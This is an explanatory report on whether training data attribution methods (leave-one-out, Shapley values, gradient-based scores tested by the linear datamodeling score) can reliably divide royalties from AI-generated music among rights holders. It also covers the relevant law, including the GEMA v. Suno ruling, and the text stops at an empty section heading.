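# Can training data attribution be made reliable enough to pay rights holders?

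## What attribution-based royalties are and what they need

Training data attribution estimates how much each item in a model's training set contributed to the model or to one of its outputs. An attribution-based royalty uses these estimates to divide revenue. For example, when a music generator earns revenue, the owners of the works in its training set receive shares based on their works' estimated contributions. These owners, called "rights holders" in this report, may be songwriters, performers, publishers or labels. A rights holder's "catalog" is the set of works they own in the training data.

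Music companies have started to act on the idea. Warner Music Group agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel, which sells attribution technology. A month later, the Canadian collecting society SOCAN announced a partnership with Musical AI, another attribution company, with payments to creators still to come, according to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026). Meanwhile, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, but they drew only 1–3% of its streams, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer that month already had at least one such track in their playlists, according to Wendel (2026) in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*.

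### Why a generated track differs from a stream

When someone streams a song, there is no doubt about which song was played. Spotify pools its revenue and pays each track's owners according to its share of all streams, as Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Computational Copyright*, which proposes royalties for generated music. If the pool holds $1 million and a track accounts for 0.01% of streams, its owners get $100.

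YouTube has a harder task, because its users upload videos with other people's music in them. Its Content ID system compares each upload with fingerprints of known recordings, and when it finds a match, it directs the video's revenue to the music's owner. Critics complain about the false matches Content ID makes, but anyone can check a disputed match by playing the two recordings.

A generated track usually doesn't contain any existing recording that could be identified by matching. Thousands of works each slightly changed the same model parameters, and the model used those parameters to generate the track.

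### What training does to a model

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training Report* illustrates training with a tiny model that predicts a company's sales from its advertising. A first guess might be sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, where the parameters are 2 and 5,000. Training measures the average squared error between the predictions and past sales, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The parameters might end up as 50 and 7,500.

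Nobody can solve directly for the best values of billions of parameters, so training proceeds in small steps. For any one example, the gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would most increase the loss on that example. Training moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction, then repeats with the next batch of examples.

Music generators are trained with the same loop but predict something different. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes MusicGen, an open text-to-music model. MusicGen's audio compressor cuts sound into 50 frames a second and stores each frame as four tokens, each a code number from a list of 2,048 entries. A second of music is therefore 200 tokens, and a 30-second clip is 6,000. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is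 the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the recording. The loss is about 7.6 per token if the model gives all 2,048 entries equal probability, and about 1.4 if it gives the right token a probability of one quarter. Diffusion models, the other large family, instead receive a compressed recording with noise added and must predict the noise, but the loss, gradient and small step work as before.

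The sales example already shows the difficulty for royalties. Once training ends, the 50 is the joint result of every past record, and no part of it belongs to the March figures. Songs in a music generator are even more entangled, because each song's gradient depends on the model's parameters when it trains on that song, and so on all the songs before it. Songs can also substitute for one another. If two have similar chords and rhythm, removing either one may change little, even though removing both changes a lot.

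The result of training also depends on chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the training seed fixes these choices, so two runs on identical works with different seeds end with different parameters.

Many models also go through fine-tuning, which is further training, usually on a smaller or more specialised dataset. Anyone reading an attribution score needs to know which stage of training it covers. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing audio generator, Stable Audio Open, on the catalogs of 22 artists and measured what each catalog contributed. They did not measure how much the recordings from the generator's original training shaped the sound.

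### Three kinds of evidence

The parameters hold no ledger of who contributed what, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, distinguish estimates of influence, searches for similarity, and records of inputs. (Most of them work at Neutune, a company whose own generator keeps input records, so they have a stake in the comparison.)

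Influence is how much a model's output, or its loss on that output, would change if a training item were removed or weighted differently. The direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without the item and compare the two models, which gives the leave-one-out effect. Suppose the original model gives a track a log-likelihood of −900, and a model retrained without one catalog gives it −930. The catalog's effect on that track is then 30. The effect is negative if removing the catalog makes the model more likely to produce the track. Retraining for every catalog costs far too much for commercial use, so most methods estimate the effect from gradients. Kim and colleagues consider these estimates not yet reliable enough to base payments on, partly because only retraining can verify them.

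Similarity-based attribution credits the training works that most resemble the output. It needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works on any generator, and it suits cases of memorisation, where a model reproduces all or a recognisable part of a training work. In *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a Munich court held that reproducing memorised works in a generator's outputs infringed copyright, though the judgment is not yet final. Most outputs do not reproduce a particular work, however, and for these, resemblance is weak evidence that a training work influenced the output. A drum pattern may occur in hundreds of training tracks, and the track that sounds closest may have influenced the output no more than the others.

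An input record is a log of the works a system received when generating an output, such as a reference recording whose sound the user wants to borrow. With a complete log, nobody has to infer from the sound whether a work was an input. However, the log omits works that affected the output only through training, and a work in the log may have had no effect on the output. Kim and colleagues tested for such an effect by swapping one reference recording for another and checking whether the output's timbre changed with it.

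Sellers use the word "attribution" for quite different kinds of products, so a buyer has to ask what evidence a product relies on. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* uses the word only for causal links between training works and outputs, not for systems that flag similarity.

### The path of one payment

Suppose a songwriter licenses forty songs to the operator of a music generator. The operator adds them to the training set and records who owns what. This takes some care because a recorded song has both a composition and a recording, which often have different owners. The operator then trains the model and opens the service.

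Revenue comes from subscriptions, licences for commercial use, advertising and commissions. Suppose the operator assigns $100 of one month's royalty money to one popular generated track. An attribution method gives each catalog a score for that track, and a payout rule turns the scores into shares. If the songwriter's catalog scores 6 and two others score 3 and 1, a proportional rule pays them $60, $30 and $10. A rule based only on rank, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, pays about $55, $27 and $18. An equal split pays about $33 each. Deng and colleagues simulate all three rules, and the scores themselves give no reason to prefer one. Some companies skip the scores and divide revenue by each owner's portion of the training set, which is simpler but pays the same whether or not anyone generates music in that owner's style.

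At the end of the month the songwriter receives a statement with a line for $60 and thinks it is too low. The songwriter could object that the ownership record is wrong or that the operator undercounted the track's revenue, which are both familiar disputes from streaming. Disputing the score of 6 would be a new kind of objection. The songwriter may be unable to point to any passage in the track as evidence, and recomputing the score requires the model, the training data and the exact settings of the method. The most direct check would be to retrain the model without the forty songs, preferably several times with different seeds, and somebody would have to pay for the retraining.

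### What "reliable enough" could mean

Royalties have never required perfect measurement. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026), a law firm article, proposes that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose", and points out that existing royalty systems rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. This seems right but incomplete. A statistician can calculate the likely error of a random sample of radio plays from how it was drawn, whereas finding the error of an attribution score requires experiments. A scheme that pays based on scores needs them to be in the right order, of the right size, stable across repeated runs, hard to manipulate, and checkable by the person being paid.

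Researchers have mostly tested whether methods rank the effects of removing training data in the right order. The standard measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), is the rank correlation between the predicted effects of removing sets of training data and the actual effects, measured by retraining. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement. In a test of this kind on models that generate notes rather than audio, Deng and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 for two gradient-based methods and 0.01 to 0.07 for three measures of musical similarity. They call the gradient-based results "reasonably high", but these are modest for someone whose payment would depend on them. If predictions and effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.41 means that the method puts about 64 of every 100 pairs of removed sets in the right order, compared with 50 by chance.

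The rank-based payout above needs only the right order, but a proportional payout also needs calibration, which means that scores agree with true effects in size. Zhang and colleagues compared two gradient-based methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK, on their 22 catalogs. The methods did equally well on rank correlation, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. Dividing each score by the total removes a factor common to all catalogs, but not errors that differ between catalogs. Zhang and colleagues found such errors too. For 6 of the 22 catalogs under EKFAC, and 3 under D-TRAK, the scores tended to go down where the measured contribution went up.

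Stability means that the songwriter's 6 would still be a 6 if the operator ran everything again. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a study of scores for how difficult training examples are, defines a score's reliability as the part of the differences between items that would reappear after retraining with a new seed. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained models on many different subsets of their data and measured how much of the variation in the outputs was due to the subset and how much to the seed. For a small image classifier, the seed's part was typically 3.43 times as large as the data's part. For two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. None of these is a music generator, and the spread suggests that an operator would have to measure the ratio on its own model. Averaging over five retrainings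 divides the seed's variance by five but takes five times as much computation.

Attribution scores are noisy, and this noise adds to the noise in the model's outputs. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and compared attribution rankings across seeds and saved versions of a model. Stability ranged from 0.70 to 0.85 for individual training tasks and from 0.72 to 0.91 after grouping tasks by origin. This small gain mildly favours paying by catalog over paying by song. The study also warns that two methods can each be repeatable and still disagree about which items deserve the credit. An operator therefore can't establish that its scores are right just by showing that they are repeatable.

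Once payments depend on attribution scores, people have a reason to manipulate them. Zhang and colleagues describe how creators can subtly process their scores before reporting them. A creator who evens out the scores across outputs without changing the average looks like a steadier contributor and comes out ahead under any contract that pays a fixed fee plus a royalty proportional to the score. Zhang and colleagues propose having someone other than the creator compute the scores. A cruder method is to inflate consumption instead. Deng and colleagues' proposal multiplies each work's contribution to a generated track by that track's consumption, so fake plays would send money to whichever catalogs scored well on the track, even if the scores were perfect. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent.

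To check a score, a payee first needs to know what the model was trained on, and developers disclose little about this. In Modrzejewski and colleagues' tables of music generation systems, 43 of 105 entries describe the training data only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. For such a system, a rights holder cannot confirm that a work was in the training set, let alone what it contributed. Listening to the outputs is not enough, since the similarity measures that Deng and colleagues tested barely tracked the effects of retraining. Deng and colleagues conclude that regulators would have to require access to the model itself. But if every payee had full access, rights holders could compute scores freely, find out what kind of song scores well and supply more of it. Zhang and colleagues would give the oversight to a third party such as an auditor or a collecting society, which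 could recompute the scores on its members' behalf.

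## Deciding what the payment should measure

The songwriter with forty songs received $60 because an attribution method gave their catalog a score of 6. The operator has to decide what that score should measure before anyone can ask whether it is accurate. People who propose royalties for generated music use "contribution" in at least four senses, and who gets paid depends on which one the operator chooses.

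### Four definitions and two near-identical songs

The leave-one-out effect of work i is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full training set and v(S) is the value of a model trained on the set of works S. That value could be, for example, the log-likelihood the model gives to a particular generated track.

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on cooperative games. If the operator added works to the training set one at a time and trained a new model from scratch after each addition, each work would change v by an amount that depends on which works were already there. A work's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

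Payment based on resemblance goes to the works that sound most like the output, while payment based on presence goes in equal amounts to every work in the training set.

Suppose two songs, A and B, are nearly identical. Either one gives the model the same ability, worth 1, and adding the other changes nothing. The leave-one-out effect of A is 1 − 1 = 0, because B is still there when A is removed. The effect of B is 0 for the same reason, although removing both songs would destroy the whole ability. The Shapley value instead averages what each song adds over every order in which the songs could be added. A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after. Both orders are equally likely, so each song gets 1/2.

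Now add two songs that make no difference to the model's ability to produce the output. Song C happens to sound as much like the output as A and B do, and song D sounds nothing like it. With a royalty of $12, the four definitions divide the money like this:

| Basis of payment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $6 | $6 | $0 | $0 |
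| Resemblance to the output | $4 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Presence in the training set | $3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |

In *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) base their main argument against leave-one-out payments on the case of two owners with nearly identical data. They add that the problem can arise without exact duplicates. If a training set has very many sources, each one's leave-one-out effect may shrink towards zero because the others make up for its absence.

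Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. Suppose a model gains an ability worth 1 only if it trains on both of two songs. Removing either song destroys the ability, so each has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2 when there is only 1 to share. The Shapley values are again 1/2 each, and they always add up to the total value.

The result also depends on who owns what. If one publisher owns both A and B and the operator measures whole catalogs, then removing the publisher's catalog lowers the model's performance by 1, and the publisher gets full credit even under leave-one-out. If the publisher then sells B, both owners score 0, though neither the music nor the model has changed. A contract therefore has to specify the unit of measurement as well as the definition.

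### A royalty built on leave-one-out effects

Deng and colleagues built their royalty model, which they call Generative Content ID after YouTube's system, on the leave-one-out effect. The value they measure is the log-likelihood of the generated music given the user's prompt. When a model writes music note by note, a passage's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its notes, so a training song's effect on the passage is the sum of its effects on the notes. This is convenient for licensing because a payment can be based on only the part of a track that is licensed. If a song's effect is 2 on a track's verse, 5 on its chorus and −1 on its ending, the total is 6, but an advertiser who licenses only the chorus would trigger a payment based on 5.

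Deng and colleagues used gradients to estimate these effects for two models, one trained on 5,000 excerpts from a piano competition and the other fine-tuned on 28,000 transcriptions of pop songs.

Musical similarity has a near-zero correlation with the effects of retraining, but the two agree to some extent for the most influential songs. When Deng and colleagues ranked the pop songs by estimated influence, the top few were clearly more similar to the generated music than the rest. Surprisingly, similarity rose again among the songs with the most negative influence, though this was obvious with only one of the three similarity measures. Listeners who rated the similarity of generated and training pieces from 1 to 5 gave ratings with the same U-shape. The ranking is an estimate, so its errors could explain some of the shape.

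A retraining experiment gives firmer evidence that measuring resemblance misses songs that really contributed. Deng and colleagues retrained models without "hidden influencers", their term for songs with high estimated influence and low similarity. Over five runs, the retrained models gave a generated piece a significantly lower likelihood. A scheme that pays by resemblance would give the owners of these songs little or nothing.

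Even if payment is based on influence, somebody has to decide how many training works share the payment for each generated piece. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, the top 1% of songs received 59.6% of the money when the payment for each piece went only to its highest-scoring training song, and the top 1% received 2.6% when it was split equally among the piece's top 500 songs.

### A royalty built on Shapley values

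Wang and colleagues propose the Shapley royalty share, which treats the copyright owners as players in a cooperative game. The value of a group of owners S is how much their data raises the log-likelihood of the generated work x, compared with a baseline model trained only on public-domain material:

v(S) = log p_S(x) − log p_∅(x)

A model trained on the baseline material and the group's data assigns x the probability p_S(x), and the baseline model assigns it p_∅(x). If the baseline model gives a track a log-likelihood of −960 and the full model gives it −900, the owners divide the increase of 60 between them. Because training involves chance, v should be an average over several runs.

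With n owners, the Shapley value of owner i is

φ_i = (1/n) × Σ_k [average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all groups S of k − 1 other owners],

where k runs from 1 to n. The owner's share of the royalty is φ_i divided by the sum of all owners' values, with negative values set to zero first.

The argument for this formula is that it's the only one with all four of these properties. The values add up to the total. Two owners who would add the same amount to every group get the same value. An owner who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. Values add across outputs, so calculating them track by track and adding the results gives the same answer as calculating them for the whole month. But some of these properties disappear when the operator turns the values into percentages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding up to the total loses its meaning once only ratios matter, and suggest looking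 at related formulas that drop this requirement.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning models on every combination of a few sources. For paintings, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, and the baseline model had trained on the rest of a large art collection. The painter whose style the image followed got the highest share, and when a prompt asked for a mixture of styles, the painters it named shared the money. In a language version with five sources, a collection of medical abstracts got the most credit for a medical abstract, followed by a collection of full medical papers.

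These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues judge them by whether the money went to the source that looked or read most like the output. The results are therefore a poor test of whether Shapley values find contributors whose work doesn't resemble the output. They also don't contradict Deng and colleagues' findings. Four famous painters with distinct styles are a much easier case than 28,000 pop songs, and even among the pop songs, the most influential ones tended to be similar to the output.

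One of the experiments shows a weakness of paying in percentages. Wang and colleagues generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four brands treated as copyright owners. The four brands' shares came out almost equal. They regard this as a good result, since no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But the percentages add up to 100 however small the total contribution is, so the four brands would split a full royalty for a logo even if none of them contributed much to it. An operator could avoid this by scaling the royalty to v(N), so that it pays little when the baseline model could have produced nearly the same logo.

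The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires a model for every possible group of owners, which means 2ⁿ models for n owners. That is 16 models for four painters and about 4.2 million for the 22 artist catalogs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Measuring the leave-one-out effects of those catalogs takes only 23. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners who each supply a lot of data, and warn that shares for very small sources would be noisy. They suggest calculating shares for a sample of transactions and applying the averages to the day's revenue, which reduces the number of outputs to analyze but not the number of models. They also concede that an owner might gain by submitting copies of the same data.

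Wang and colleagues also sketch a way to set the developer's share, by adding the developer as a player without whom no group has any value. With songs A and B, the developer adds 1 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, so the developer gets 2/3 and each song gets 1/6. With n interchangeable songs, the developer's share is n/(n + 1). At 99 songs, the developer keeps 99% and the songwriters divide the remaining 1%. Songwriters who can easily replace one another also have little bargaining power in an ordinary market, but they may not accept this division as fair.

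### Works with negative influence

Both the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value can be negative. In Wang and colleagues' language experiment, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, much of it not in English, made the medical abstract less likely, so it had a negative Shapley value. Deng and colleagues' U-shape suggests the same can happen to songs that sound like the output.

The probabilities that a model gives to all its possible outputs add up to 1, so a work that makes some outputs more likely must make others less likely. Every work that affects the model therefore has negative influence on some outputs. This doesn't mean that the work is bad or that the model would be better off without it.

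A payer still has to decide how to handle negative scores. Suppose three catalogs score 5, 3 and −2 on a track that earned $120 in royalties. Dividing the royalties in proportion to the scores gives $100, $60 and −$40, so the third owner would owe money because a customer generated a track unlike their music. No rights holder is likely to agree to that. Wang and colleagues replace negative scores with zero, which would give $75, $45 and $0.

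When scores are noisy, setting negative scores to zero can pay catalogs that had no effect. Suppose a catalog has no real effect on any track but scores +2 half the time and −2 the other half. Setting the negative scores to zero raises its average from 0 to 1, so it gets paid. The more of these catalogs there are, the less money goes to the real contributors.

The operator could instead add up each catalog's scores over the month and set only a negative total to zero. The noise then largely cancels out, but owners of unusual music may go unpaid. A catalog of throat singing might score +50 on the one track that uses it and −0.1 on each of a thousand pop tracks, for a total of −50 and no payment. A better compromise may be to measure how much scores vary between training seeds, ignore scores too small to distinguish from chance, and pay for the remaining positive scores track by track. This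 would underpay works that have a real but small influence on many tracks.

### What the law asks for

Copyright law has mostly dealt with a different question, whether somebody copied a protected work. In *GEMA v. Suno*, the German collecting society GEMA sued the music generator Suno over six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that GEMA prompted the generator with titles, lyrics and musical styles, repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and documented the outputs most similar to the originals.

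The Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July 2026. It found that the songs were recognisable in the outputs, that the model had therefore memorised them, and that storing them in the model's parameters was itself a reproduction. Suno relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which permits some copying for automated analysis. The court rejected this defence because copies inside the model do not serve further analysis, and because Suno had obtained the recordings by circumventing YouTube's technical protection. It also held Suno, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the outputs.

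Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that, under the court's rule, unlicensed training infringes if the model then reproduces the works on relatively simple prompts. Reproduction also mattered when the court considered American law, which was relevant because some of the training took place in the United States. American judges had earlier found training to be fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* explains that the Munich court distinguished those cases largely because the models had not reproduced the training works for users.

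This is a first-instance judgment. Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026) reports that Suno disagreed and would consider an appeal, and in October Kim and colleagues still described the judgment as not final. Its central idea is also contested. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some copyright experts think a model contains no copy of the work, because it stores only scattered information and assembles an output from probabilities when someone prompts it. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found no memorisation in the image generator it considered, and that case is under appeal.

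Even if the Munich judgment stands, it won't establish how an operator should divide a royalty. GEMA's evidence showed that Suno's model could reproduce six songs, but not how often ordinary users got such outputs or how much the six songs contributed to the model's other outputs. The court ordered Suno to pay damages but has not set an amount, and it recognised that the extent of infringement and harm may be hard to determine. A hidden influencer in Deng and colleagues' sense, whose music never becomes recognisable in an output, would receive nothing if payment depended on reproduction.

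In the European Union, lawmakers and creators are debating payments that would not depend on reproduction. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that societies representing authors have proposed payment when a work has been used and has influenced an output, but that nobody has yet specified which factors would establish such influence. Every training work moves the model's parameters a little, so on a literal reading nearly every work has influenced nearly every output, and the proposal would in effect pay for a work's presence in the training data. A narrower rule would need either a minimum amount of influence or payments that grow with the amount, and both require measuring influence.

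The European Parliament has kept several options open. According to SCL's *European Parliament Committee says protect copyrighted work used by generative AI* (2026), its Legal Affairs Committee looked for ways to ensure fair remuneration when AI companies use protected works to generate outputs. A summary in IPPT's *EU-Report and motion on copyright and generative AI* mentions payment for use in training, possibly through flat-rate fees, which would need no influence scores. Compromise amendments published by the copyright campaign group COMMUNIA (2026) favour voluntary collective licences for each sector. The outcome was a non-binding resolution of 10 March, the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026).

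Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, examined forty laws, court decisions and policy documents, mainly from the EU and the United States, and found none that creates a general duty to acknowledge to authors that their works were used in training. For now, an operator that bases payments on influence does so because a contract requires it.

### Does causing an output earn a payment?

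The argument for a causal measure is that the operator earns money from what the model can do, so the money should go to the works that gave it that ability. Song C in the example above sounds like the output but made no difference to it, and it's hard to see why its owner should take a third of the royalty away from the owners of A and B. A listener may not notice a rhythm guitar low in the mix, but the guitarist still expects a fee. Deng and colleagues also argue that if hidden influencers earn nothing, their owners have less reason to license their music, and future models will be worse.

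One objection is that causal contribution depends on what other people have written. If the training set contains a hundred near-identical songs, each has a Shapley value of 1/100, but the other ninety-nine don't make it any less skilful or original. Few people object when a common product sells for less than a rare one, which supports using the Shapley value to estimate market worth but doesn't show that the songwriter deserves less.

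A more serious problem is that these measures don't account for whether one work was copied from another. Suppose A is an original hit, B is a soundalike that someone wrote a year later, and the two have the same effect on the model. Any causal measure that treats equal effects equally must pay their owners the same. Who copied whom matters to most people and under copyright law, but that information has to come from outside the attribution method.

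It's also debatable whether log-likelihood captures the right effect. It measures how readily a model would produce one exact output, whereas customers pay for music they like. A training recording could raise the likelihood of a track because both have the same background hiss. Wang and colleagues describe their measure as a stand-in for the unknown revenue that each group of owners could have generated without the others. Han and colleagues split attribution scores into levels and find that part of each score is common to all of a model's outputs. They consider this shared part closer in scope to a general payment for training than to a reward for one track.

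Some people reject the causal approach because they think the operator owes money for using the work, whether or not it benefits from doing so. Someone who rents a car for a week pays for the week even if the car stays in the garage. On this view, a rights holder's claim arises when the operator copies the work into the training set, and a low influence score does not defeat it. Legal scholars cited by Han and colleagues have proposed payments of this kind, either a general payment for training or a lump sum based on the provider's revenue.

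The rental argument is convincing on whether the operator owes anything at all, especially if the operator never asked permission. It is little help in dividing an agreed sum among thousands of owners who have all licensed their work, because paying the same for each work would reward whoever uploads the most. A causal measure seems the best of the four for dividing the sum, provided that the contract covers imitations and recognisable copies separately.

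The Shapley value is the better of the two causal measures for songs A and B, but most of the methods that are practical to run, including those that Deng and colleagues used, approximate leave-one-out effects. An operator could reduce the problem by searching the training set for near-duplicates, measuring the effect of removing each group as a whole, and dividing the group's credit among its members. For A and B, this takes one retraining and gives each song 1/2.

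## Testing attribution scores by retraining

An operator that has decided what to pay for still needs evidence that its attribution scores measure that. Looking through the top-ranked works is a poor check because it amounts to judging how much they resemble the output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed a better test in *TRAK*, which also introduced an attribution method of the same name. Accurate scores should predict how an output changes when the model is trained on different data, so researchers can record the predictions, retrain the model and compare them with the results.

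### The standard test

The test produces the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which works like this:

1. Choose an output, such as a generated track, and compute an attribution score for every training work.
2. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size. Half the training set is the usual choice.
3. Train a new model on each subset, ideally several times with different seeds, and record the average log-likelihood these models give to the output.
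4. Add up the scores of the works in each subset. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by recorded log-likelihood, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Researchers repeat this for many outputs and average the results. The same retrained models serve for all the outputs, so only the subsets and seeds add to the training cost. In symbols, if S₁ to S_m are the subsets, f(S_j) is the log-likelihood after training on S_j, and τ_i is the score of work i, then for one output

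LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(S_m)], [Σ τ_i over S₁, …, Σ τ_i over S_m] )

Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks.

Suppose a training set consists of four catalogs. The songwriter's catalog W has a score of 6 for a track, and catalogs X, Y and Z have scores of 3, 1 and 0. The operator retrains on four subsets of two catalogs each:

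| Subset | Prediction | Measured log-likelihood | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 9 | −905 | 1 | 1 |
| W and Z | 6 | −921 | 2 | 3 |
| X and Y | 4 | −918 | 3 | 2 |
| Y and Z | 1 | −940 | 4 | 4 |

Two subsets are out of place by one rank each, so Σd² is 2 and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Random guesses would score at least this high one time in six. Real tests use many more subsets. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 trained models are enough to estimate the LDS. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, trains several models on each, and averages over up to 2,000 outputs.

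The operator could skip the attribution method and find the scores that best fit the retraining results. This works well, but Park and colleagues estimate that it can take tens or even hundreds of thousands of retrained models, while checking an existing set of scores takes hundreds.

Scores on this test are usually far below 1. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested a new gradient-based method on GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained 500 models, five on each of 100 subsets. EK-FAC, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues used on music, had an LDS of 0.39. Faster gradient-based methods scored between 0.06 and 0.34 at their most accurate settings, and a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts scored 0.01. Deng and colleagues' results on music showed the same pattern.

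### Removing half the data and removing one catalog

A high LDS shows that the scores predict how removing a random half of the training set changes the model's output. A royalty dispute is more likely to be about the effect of removing one catalog, which the same scores may not predict well.

The near-identical songs A and B both have leave-one-out effects of 0. In a test that retrains on random halves of the data, the ability they provide, worth 1, is always present when A is in the subset. When A is missing, the ability is present only half the time, because that is how often B is in the subset. The best score for predicting the results is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for each song, which is also its Shapley value. A method that correctly estimated the leave-one-out effects would do worse on this test than one that gave each song 1/2.

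Results on real models also depend on how much data is removed. *ExPLAIND* (2025) compares several attribution methods on a model that recognises handwritten digits. TRAK had the highest LDS at every subset size except the largest, where the subsets kept 99.9% of the data and the paper's own method did best. An operator that pays by catalog should therefore look for results from tests that remove about as much data as a catalog contains.

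It should also check how the researchers drew the subsets. If they drew individual songs, about three quarters of the half-size subsets would contain between 17 and 23 of the songwriter's forty songs. With so little variation, the test would be a weak check on the catalog's total score. In *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead build subsets from whole contributors. They warn that the sum of the scores of a contributor's items can differ from the contributor's actual effect.

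Adding up individual scores also misses effects that depend on the combination of songs. Suppose A and B are near-duplicates, C and D are near-duplicates, and the model gains an ability only if it trains on one song from each pair. Four of the six possible two-song subsets give the model the ability. All four songs play the same role, so a fair method gives them equal scores, and adding those scores predicts the same result for all six subsets. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that very different joint effects can lead to identical individual scores, so a test of those scores can't distinguish between the effects.

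### Errors in the test itself

In the example above, the model trained on the subset with X and Y gave the track a log-likelihood of −918, and the model trained on the subset with W and Z gave it −921. The difference might come from the catalogs or from the training seeds. If it came from the seeds, the method scored lower on the test because it didn't predict random variation.

Vary and colleagues worked out how much this matters. Their noise ratio is the variance in a model's output due to the seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Seed noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and results. It does spread the results out, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of both quantities. The correlation therefore shrinks:

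observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + noise ratio / seeds per subset)

This is the same correction that Charles Spearman derived in 1904 for measurements with errors. The table shows what a researcher would observe if the true correlation were 0.5, using the noise ratios from Vary and colleagues' three models:

| Model | Noise ratio | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
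| GPT-2-small (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| BERT (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

A seller that uses too few seeds could thus report a low LDS for a good method. Comparing scores between models is also risky, because with five seeds each, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 on the image classifier would appear slightly worse than one with a true correlation of 0.42 on GPT-2-small.

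Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it, which requires only two seeds per subset. Averaging more models per subset would also reduce the noise, but the same budget would cover fewer subsets. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 100 across subsets, and models trained on the same subset with different seeds have a variance of 80. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 40, so the remaining 60 comes from differences in the data. An observed correlation of 0.40 is then corrected to 0.40 × √(100/60), or about 0.52.

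To check this, they trained 12,000 image classifiers and fine-tuned 16,000 small language models. Two seeds and a correction reproduced the usual five-seed LDS just as accurately, with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. The advantage grows as the required accuracy rises. According to their error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging and about four times as many with the correction. (The formula strictly applies to ordinary correlation, not rank correlation. They convert between the two by assuming that predictions and results are jointly normal, which was a close approximation in their experiments.)

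Using too few subsets causes another error, because rank correlation tends to be too low in small samples. Vary and colleagues correct this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the example with four subsets, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so tau is 2/3. Their formula, ((m + 1)ρ − 3τ) / (m − 2), then changes the LDS from 0.8 to 1.0. That figure is unreliable for a single track, because the correction is right only on average. Averaged over 2,000 images, the LDS was as accurate from 32 subsets with the correction as from 96 without it.

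The attribution scores are noisy too. Averaging them over several models helps, and Vary and colleagues could usually predict from two sets of scores how well an average of more sets would do. It makes sense to correct for seed noise in the retrained models, because that noise is a fault in the test. But noise in the scores affects the payments, so an operator that pays from a single set of scores should report the LDS of that set.

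### Removing one work at a time

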